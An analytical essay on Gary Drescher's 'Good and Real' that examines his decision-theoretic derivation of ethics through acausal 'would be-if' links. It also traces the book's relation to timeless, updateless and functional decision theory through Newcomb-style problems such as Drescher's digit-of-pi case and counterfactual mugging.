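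If the pairing is random, defectors average exactly $1 more than cooperators, whatever the proportion of each. So Drescher can say only that people who take his advice leave richer than they would if they *all* stopped taking it, whereas in Newcomb's problem he could say that they leave richer than people who don't take it.

### Helping someone who will never help you

Drescher moves from the prisoner's dilemma to ethics by dropping the assumption that the person you help is the person who helps you. Suppose a woman driving home at night sees a stranger's car in a ditch. Stopping will take an hour, and she'll never see him again. Last winter somebody else stopped for her. Her choice about the stranger may mirror that person's choice about her, although that person will never know what she does. If she drove on, people in her position would drive on, and nobody would have stopped for her.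 She already knows that somebody did stop, just as the agent with the transparent boxes knows that the million is there. Drescher thinks she should still help the stranger for the sake of having been helped herself.

On this account, an action can cause more harm than good to the agent's interests and still serve her goals. Drescher remarks that this begins to sound like the golden rule or Kant's categorical imperative. In chapter 7, he contrasts the everyday question "What's in it for me?", which is about an action's causal effects, with "How would I like it if others treated me that way?", which brings in the acausal links. Clark thinks this gives both principles a rational basis that requires nothing beyond the physical world and the goal-seeking machines in it.

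Drescher's view only partly resembles Kant's. Kant asked whether an agent could will that everyone act on her principle, and he thought the answer was binding whatever she wanted. Drescher asks what other people would do if the agent acted in a certain way, and the answer matters to her because of what she wants. He therefore has a reply to someone who answers "What if everybody did that?" with "They won't." His argument depends only on the people whose choices mirror the agent's. But if there are few of them, she has correspondingly little reason to help.

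Drescher's closest predecessor is the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who coined the term superrationality for the assumption that ideally rational players in the same position, who know this about each other, will make the same choice. Drescher tries to explain why the matching choices give a player a reason to act. He uses the relation he already applied to the raised hand and the boxes, then extends it to third parties. McCluskey accepts both superrationality and its extension to morality, but not Drescher's argument for them. As with the boxes, he thinks the real explanation is a counterintuitive kind of causation.

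### Moral feelings and the hitchhiker

People who stop for a stranger rarely think about whose choices mirror their own, but Drescher claims that they still respond to the acausal links. Silas Barta's *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* (2010) quotes the passage, from pages 318–319 of the book. Drescher says that the pull towards one-boxing and the pull towards altruism both involve acausal means-end links, and that a person can feel either pull even if she resists it. She treats the link as a means to an end, because noticing it inclines her to act, even though she doesn't think of it that way. He suspects that natural selection favoured minds that act on means-end links "without insisting that they be causal". People who don't see their intuitions this way tend to think they are perceiving that the other person just *deserves* good treatment or, in the case of retribution,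 bad treatment.

Applied to retribution, Drescher's reasoning may have the uncomfortable consequence of justifying some acts of pointless revenge. If other people can foresee that a woman would retaliate, her retaliating is linked to their leaving her alone. Suppose someone has wronged her anyway, and punishing him now would deter nobody. She would be in much the same position as the agent who, on Drescher's advice, leaves $1,000 beside a visibly empty box.

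Barta develops the idea, calling a subjunctive acausal means-end link a SAMEL and a causal one a CaMEL. Choosing an ice cream flavour is normally not a moral matter, and one can choose well by considering only CaMELs. It becomes a moral matter if eating the favourite flavour would shorten another person's life. An ideal agent would then also notice that if she put her own taste first, others in the same position would do the same. As Barta reads Drescher, people tend to call actions ethical when they implicitly recognize SAMELs, and selfish when they recognize only CaMELs.

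His main example is Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man is dying in the desert. Omega, a perfect predictor, will rescue him only if it predicts he will pay it one cent once he has recovered. When the time comes to pay, he is already safe, and paying can't cause any further benefit. But only a man who would pay is rescued. Barta calls such a situation a Parfitian filter, and he thinks natural selection is another. Parents who didn't care enough for their children left fewer descendants, so most parents today do care.

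Barta then compares two explanations of parental care. In the first, parents value their children's welfare as well as their own. In the second, they value only their own, but are limited to ways of deciding that survive natural selection. He says the two predict the same behaviour, and he prefers the second because it assumes less. He insists he doesn't mean this as a cynical view of parents.

The first commenter under the post rejected this argument. Parents clearly include their children's welfare in their utility functions, the commenter wrote, so standard decision theory explains what they do. People who hate to betray a friend aren't playing the textbook prisoner's dilemma, because their real payoffs include a heavy penalty for betrayal. In the commenter's account, the hitchhiker promises to pay, an ordinary driver judges from his body language that he means it, and he later pays because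 he would dislike breaking his word more than losing the money.

The commenter has the better explanation of parental care. Omega responds to what this particular hitchhiker would do, whereas natural selection acted on what a mother's ancestors did, and she resembles them because she has their genes. It would be odd to conclude that she would never have been born if she neglected her child, just as it is odd to stay out of a seminary in order to lack a gene. Ordinary causation is also enough to explain why the genes spread, since they made parents keep children alive. The commenter's treatment of the hitchhiker is less satisfying, because it changes the case. Barta's hitchhiker makes no promise, and his rescuer doesn't have to guess.

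Barta also uses SAMELs to answer Joshua Greene, whose dissertation reviews experiments on moral judgement. Participants defended a judgement by pointing to some bad consequence. When the experimenters ruled that consequence out, the participants kept their judgement and said they just knew the action was wrong. Greene sees this as poor reasoning. Barta replies that someone responding correctly to an acausal link couldn't point to a future benefit either. That is true, but someone with a baseless taboo also couldn't point to one.

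Defectors earn an extra dollar, which is a problem for Drescher's own evolutionary claim, because selection then favours defecting if partners meet at random. Let *a* be the probability that a cooperator's partner cooperates, and *b* the probability that a defector's partner does. Cooperators then average 99*a* and defectors 99*b* + 1, so cooperators do better only if *a* − *b* is above 1/99, about one percentage point. This could easily happen among relatives, or where people can judge each other's character and choose their partners. Natural selection could therefore produce people who act *as if* they recognized acausal links. But they would do better because their partners cooperated more often, which is weak evidence that their feelings detect a further, acausal relation.

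### Those whose choices don't mirror ours

A cow makes no choice about a farmer that mirrors his choice about her. Drescher's step to third parties helps a little, because the one who benefits from the farmer's kindness doesn't have to be a reasoner. The farmer can still gain from being kind if somebody else's treatment of him mirrors his treatment of the cow. If his kindness is linked only to other farmers' kindness to cows, he gains nothing, since he isn't a cow. If it is linked to how the strong treat the weak in general, he has a reason to be kind, provided that he is sometimes weak himself. Which link exists depends on how people make such choices, and it could easily be the narrower one, since plenty of people are considerate to their neighbours but indifferent to animals.

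The difficulty is worse with someone who never expects to be at anyone's mercy. A secure tyrant has nothing to gain from other people's treatment of the powerless. Drescher could perhaps extend his reasoning about the visibly empty box, so that the tyrant would spare his subjects because he might have been one of them and would then have wanted to be spared. That would protect the powerless, but it is hard to still call it self-interest when the tyrant knows that he isn't a subject and never will be. Drescher told an audience in 2009 that a derivation of ethics might indicate what values to want, or expect, in an AI. An AI could be in the tyrant's position if it were much more powerful than people.

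Yudkowsky, who had talked with Drescher at length, thought Drescher was trying to derive far too much "ought" from decision theory, including morality itself. The examples of the cow and the tyrant suggest that Yudkowsky was right. Clark describes the ethics as "grounded in enlightened self-interest", and Drescher said in the talk that the choice to help is ultimately grounded in the agent's own goals. If a man is cruel to a creature, and no choice that affects him mirrors his own, then by this standard he has made a mistake only if he happens to care about the creature. Most people think his cruelty is wrong because of what it does to the victim. Drescher treats that thought as a misperceived means-end link (pp. 318–319), but in this case no such link exists.

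## The book's part in timeless and updateless decision theory

Drescher's argument needs a rule for working out what would be true if an agent acted differently. Yudkowsky and Dai each proposed one in August 2009, three years after *Good and Real* came out, and both rules favour one-boxing. The dated record doesn't show that they got the idea from Drescher.

The book came first on many points. In *Don't Revere The Bearer Of Good Info* (March 2009), Carl Shulman noted that Drescher had already covered much of the content of Yudkowsky's blog posts, from timeless physics to Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky said he was amazed at how far Drescher had got. After reading the introduction, he had decided to finish his own posts on free will before reading further, so that the two would write independently. The date when he arrived at timeless decision theory (TDT) is harder to establish, because he kept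 the central idea to himself. He wanted it for a PhD thesis, and he used the problem as a test for would-be AI researchers.

Dai proposed what became updateless decision theory (UDT) in the post *Towards a New Decision Theory*. In the discussion under it, he traced the idea to the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure exists physically. If that is true, Dai suggested, the consequences of a choice can only be logical consequences. He had posted a similar idea to a mailing list in 2001, five years before Drescher's book. He also said that he couldn't make sense of the book's subjunctive relation, and that Drescher hadn't particularly impressed him until they met.

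Drescher published several of the conclusions first, but there is no good evidence that either theory was derived from his. His influence is much easier to document from August 2009, when he joined the discussion on LessWrong and began finding problems with both theories.

### Setting the output of a computation

TDT relies on causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. A causal decision theorist in effect applies Pearl's method to her physical act. She cuts the arrows that lead into it and recalculates only what lies downstream, so she doesn't recalculate the benefactor's prediction.

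Yudkowsky adds a node for the output of the computation by which the agent decides. Arrows run from this node to her act and to the benefactor's simulation, since both carry out the computation. A TDT agent makes the cut above the new node, and her reasoning about Newcomb's problem goes roughly like this:

1. She holds fixed what she knows about the computation's starting state, including her own preferences.
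2. She supposes that the output is "one box". The simulation then shows her taking one box, the benefactor puts the million in, and she gets $1,000,000.
3. She supposes that the output is "both boxes". The simulation shows that instead, the large box is empty, and she gets $1,000.
4. She takes one box.

As *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) puts it formally, she chooses the action *a* that maximizes

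Σ P(*C* = *a* □→ *o* | rest of the universe) · U(*o*),

where *C* is the output of this very computation, the sum runs over the outcomes *o*, and □→ means "if the one were so, the other would be so". This is Drescher's "would be-if" relation with a procedure attached.

Under this procedure, the woman whose gene inclines her to enter a seminary has no reason to stay out. The gene influences her decision by shaping her preferences, and once she has taken those into account, her decision gives her no further evidence about the gene. Yudkowsky reasons in the same way about a gene that causes both cancer and a taste for cigarettes. However, most people probably can't observe their own utility functions, and he admits that his theory, as he formulated it, doesn't cover such agents.

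TDT also suggests a different reading of the raised hand. Whether the laws of physics lead from the ancient state to a raised hand depends partly on what Drescher's deciding computation outputs. A TDT agent could hold the ancient state fixed and vary the *mathematical* fact of where it leads. The agent then doesn't have to say that the distant past would have been different, but it must suppose that a fixed computation returned something it doesn't return, which is as impossible as 2 + 2 equalling 5.

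### Does the rule assume its answer?

Drescher wondered whether Yudkowsky was "effectively postulating the favored answer" to Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky had stipulated that an agent who alters the node for her own decision must also alter the nodes for all other instances of the same computation, and a two-boxer would reject that stipulation.

Drescher proposed an alternative, metacircular decision theory, which starts from a puzzle about supposing something false. Suppose an agent can choose among several actions, where A1 is worth 1, A2 is worth 2, and so on. She considers A7 and finds it is worth 7. Then she considers A6 and reasons: "Suppose I choose A6. I always choose the best action, and I know that one of them is worth 7. So A6 must be worth at least 7." Each step follows, but A6 is worth 6. To avoid the contradiction, she has to set aside something she knows while she considers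 A6, such as the fact that she always chooses the best action.

Different decision theories set aside different facts. Drescher's idea was to let the agent choose which facts to set aside. She picks the ones that would lead to the best result if she evaluated her actions without them. She can apply the same test to this choice, and repeat the process until another round makes no difference.

Yudkowsky replied in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*. He defended his extra node with the example of two calculators, one on its way to Mars and the other to Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. The calculators can first be compared with two sealed envelopes that contain copies of the same letter. If you haven't read the letter, you can learn what is in the Venus envelope by opening the Mars one. If you read it before the envelopes were sealed, you learn nothing new about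 one by opening the other. In causal graphs generally, if neither of two things causes the other, and you know all their common causes and haven't observed any of their common effects, learning about one shouldn't change your beliefs about the other.

The calculators seem to break this rule. You could inspect every part of both before launch without working out the product. If you then saw 56,088 appear on Mars, you would conclude that the Venus calculator shows 56,088 too. Yudkowsky therefore adds another common ancestor to the graph, the unknown result of 123 × 456. Likewise, if an agent has inspected her own program and the predictor's, and her choice is still correlated with the prediction, the graph needs a node for the unknown output of her program.

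This is a good argument for including the node, but it doesn't fully answer Drescher. A causal theorist can accept that the node belongs in the graph and still cut the graph lower down, at the physical act. The calculators show how an agent should represent her uncertainty about a computation, but not that she should choose as if she were setting its result. Yudkowsky supports that further claim mainly by arguing that agents who follow TDT get the million, and that agents who could rewrite themselves would want to be like them.

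He also had a strong objection to the metacircular theory. To judge which omissions lead to the best result, the agent already needs a way to decide what leads to what. Suppose she follows causal decision theory (CDT) and reconsiders it at 7 a.m. She will see a benefit in one-boxing whenever a predictor examines her program after 7, because her new program will then cause the prediction. If the predictor examined her at 6:59, she will see no benefit. She therefore adopts TDT for the later cases and keeps CDT for the earlier ones, and reconsidering never changes this. If she started from a different theory, she might settle on a different result.

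Drescher largely accepted this. He said his proposal had been "hastily specified and too simpleminded to be correct" and that TDT struck him as more promising than any other decision theory he knew of, including his own past and pending efforts. He hadn't yet looked carefully at UDT.

Drescher wanted to restate TDT from the point of view of a particular physical agent. He thought that he and Yudkowsky could cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma because, at some level of abstraction, they both carry out the same decision computation. But Drescher isn't identical to that computation, because he wants points for himself and none for Yudkowsky, and the computation has no such bias. He preferred to say that if he cooperated, Yudkowsky would too, in TDT's sense of "if". On this version, a person doesn't have to identify with an abstract computation to have a reason to follow the theory.

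### A million dollars and a digit of pi

Drescher's *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, from February 2010, describes a case that TDT gets wrong. The case is a variant of the transparent-boxes problem. The predictor infallibly simulates whether the agent would take just the large box on seeing a million in it. He also picks an enormously distant digit of pi and computes whether it is zero. The agent knows which digit he picked but can't calculate it, so she gives it a 10% chance of being zero. The predictor puts the million in the large box if *exactly one* of two things is true: the simulated agent takes just the large box, or the digit is zero.

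| | Digit isn't zero (90%) | Digit is zero (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated agent takes one box | Million in the box | Box empty |
| Simulated agent takes both | Box empty | Million in the box |

People who one-box on seeing the million therefore find it 90% of the time, and people who two-box find it 10% of the time. If everyone takes the $1,000 when the large box is empty, one-boxers average $900,100 and two-boxers average $101,000.

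Now suppose the agent sees the million. As TDT then stood, she had to adjust every computation that *depends on* her own, and Yudkowsky had told Drescher what this meant. A computation depends on hers if supposing that hers has a certain output lets her infer something new about the other's output, given what she already knows. So she reasons:

1. The million is there, so exactly one of the two things is true.
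2. If I took one box, the simulated agent would have taken one box, so the digit wouldn't be zero.
3. If I took both, the simulated agent would have taken both, so the digit *would* be zero.
4. The digit therefore depends on my decision.

Drescher imagined that the agent also wants very much for the digit to be zero, in which case TDT recommends taking both boxes to make it zero. The recommendation doesn't depend on this wish. If the digit always changes along with the simulation, exactly one of the two conditions holds whatever she does, so the million is there either way and taking both boxes pays $1,000 more.

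The mistake comes between steps 3 and 4. If the large box contains the million, her taking both boxes would be good *evidence* that the digit is zero. But nobody can choose the digits of pi, and two-boxers face a zero no more often than one-boxers do. In her reasoning, she should have held the digit fixed and let the contents of the large box vary. If she took both boxes, the large one would probably have been empty. The pedestrian who treats her record of safe crossings as a reason to step out makes much the same mistake.

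One commenter objected that every two-boxer who sees a million has a digit that is zero, and asked why one shouldn't choose to be one of them. Drescher answered that this is the old dispute about the transparent boxes again. He was right, so the example won't persuade anyone who takes both transparent boxes anyway. But TDT is supposed to imply that people should leave the $1,000, and here its own definition implied that they should take it.

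Yudkowsky said the example put an unfinished part of the theory "very crisply", and suggested two repairs. One was to work out which mathematical facts make which others true, as one works out which events cause which. The agent could then see that the digit doesn't depend on her. Drescher doubted that this even made sense for mathematics in general. He added that if someone did have a method for answering such questions, the rest of TDT would be unnecessary, because one could just use the method to find out whether the million would be there if she one-boxed.

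The other repair, which Yudkowsky preferred, was to distinguish what the agent learns by mathematical reasoning from what she learns by looking. She knows only from seeing the money that exactly one of the two things is true. So the graph should have arrows from the simulation and the digit to the box, and she should recalculate only along the arrows. Changing the simulation would then change the box but not the digit.

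This gives the right answer, and Yudkowsky noticed that it also helps with another case. Suppose Omega truthfully tells a player that she and her opponent make the same choice in a prisoner's dilemma, but the opponent is a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it. The player shouldn't cooperate in the hope of changing the paper. Omega found the match by comparing two finished results, so her choice and the paper each affect Omega's report but not each other.

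Drescher attacked the distinction between learning something by mathematics and learning it by looking. He asked which of the two an agent has done when she reads a result that an automatic theorem prover displays on a screen. The predictor could also simulate the universe in enough detail to prove that the box holds a million, and then tell her so. She could then know what the box holds as a mathematical theorem, with her eyes closed. Yudkowsky conceded that his rule looked a bit ad hoc and hoped it was a special case of something more elegant.

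### Choosing without discarding the other possibilities

Dai's theory handles the digit differently. A UDT agent is a program that takes all its memories and observations as input and returns an output. It treats the universe as a larger program that calls it, perhaps in several places. If it isn't sure which universe it is in, it considers all the candidates, weighted by how much it cares about each. For each possible output, it works out how those programs would run if it returned that output for this input, and it returns the output with the best expected result.

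An updateless agent never eliminates the possibilities that its input seems to rule out. In the digit problem, it doesn't treat "exactly one of the two things is true" as fixed when it sees the million. It still gives the digit a 10% chance of being zero, and one-boxing comes out ahead.

Counterfactual mugging, a problem devised by the LessWrong writer Vladimir Nesov, is a strange example of this. Omega tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that she would have paid the $100 on heads. The agent must decide whether to pay after the coin has landed heads.

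An agent who updates on what she sees gives the tails outcome no weight, so paying would only cost her $100. A UDT agent gives each outcome half the weight, as before the toss. A policy of paying is then worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950 and refusing is worth nothing, so the UDT agent pays. Yudkowsky said he didn't know how to handle the problem, which lay outside the class TDT was built for.

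He also thought that Drescher had invented it. Dai looked for it in *Good and Real*, couldn't find it, and credited Nesov with both the problem and the updateless solution. Drescher then explained that it resembles his own dual-simulation case, in which the $1,000 sits beside a visibly empty box. He said that he and Nesov both use the original probabilities even after the agent knows the result, and not only in exotic cases. He thought that Nesov's version "nicely streamlines" his own, since it needs one simulation instead of two and tells the agent how the coin landed. He also found the others' analysis more formal than his and said that formalism was not his forte.

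This exchange is the best evidence for what the book contributed to UDT. In 2006 Drescher had already recommended the behaviour that most clearly sets UDT apart, but he hadn't supplied the algorithm, and Nesov and Dai don't seem to have got the idea from him. Another participant in the thread reported having noticed a similar rule with a colleague about four months before Nesov posted his.

### The same problem written as two programs

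Drescher soon made the same criticism of UDT that he had made of TDT. Dai had modelled the digit problem as a short program in which the agent's code appears twice, once inside the predictor's simulation and once where the real agent chooses. When the agent considers a different output, the output therefore changes in both places.

Drescher pointed out that one could write the program differently, replacing the copy inside the predictor with separate code that happens to give the same answer as the agent. The two programs run identically for the output the agent actually returns. But in the new program the prediction stays the same when the agent considers another output, so UDT two-boxes. A causal theorist would say the new program is the correct one. Drescher agreed with Dai's version, but he wanted a reason for preferring it that didn't already assume the answer.

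Dai replied that a real agent wouldn't depend on someone else's translation. It would consider all possible world programs and use its input to work out which one it was in. Another commenter argued that if two translations behave differently, the problem must be underspecified. Drescher answered that the problem fully specified the physical facts. It didn't specify what would happen if the agent chose differently, but he said a decision theory is supposed to work that out.

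Drescher's position on this seems stronger to me. Dai's proposal leaves the question to a "mathematical intuition" subroutine, which is supposed to estimate what would follow from each output, and Dai acknowledged that nobody knew how to build one. Until someone builds one, whoever writes down the problem is doing part of the agent's reasoning.

Drescher's "agent simulates predictor" problem raises a further difficulty for UDT. The predictor has too little computing power to simulate the agent, so he relies on a general understanding of how she makes decisions and how powerful she is. She can simulate him, however, and so learn what he predicted. Because she has proved what the prediction is, it stays the same whichever output she considers, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. The predictor can foresee this argument without simulating her, so he leaves the large box empty and she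 gets only $1,000.

A less powerful agent, unable to simulate the predictor, could have kept treating the prediction as depending on her choice and got the million. UDT tells an agent not to discard possibilities because of what she *observes*, but here the more powerful agent discards one because of what she *calculates*. She would do better to ignore some of her calculations, but she can't ignore all of them, because she needs to calculate to make any decision. It isn't obvious which ones she should ignore.

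According to Dai, Drescher came to think that both the book's approach and the metacircular one were inadequate, and he started over from a new perspective. He thought UDT was more promising, but possibly not the right approach either.

### Functional decision theory

In 2017 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares presented functional decision theory (FDT), which combines ideas from TDT and UDT, for an audience of philosophers. An FDT agent treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would give the best outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares say that two physical systems *subjunctively depend* on a function when both compute it. For example, calculators on Mars and Venus both depend on multiplication, and an agent and her simulation both depend on her decision function.

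The term resembles Drescher's, but "subjunctive" is an ordinary word in philosophy, so the resemblance is weak evidence that it came from him. The relation it names is also narrower than his, which doesn't require a second system that computes the same thing.

FDT still needs an account of what would follow if a function returned a value that it doesn't return. Philosophers call such suppositions counterpossibles because what they suppose is impossible, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged that they had no general theory of them. The gap is hard to notice in Newcomb's problem, since anyone can draw the graph by hand and see that the simulation would change with the choice. In Drescher's example of the digit of pi, the person drawing the graph must already know that the digit would not change.
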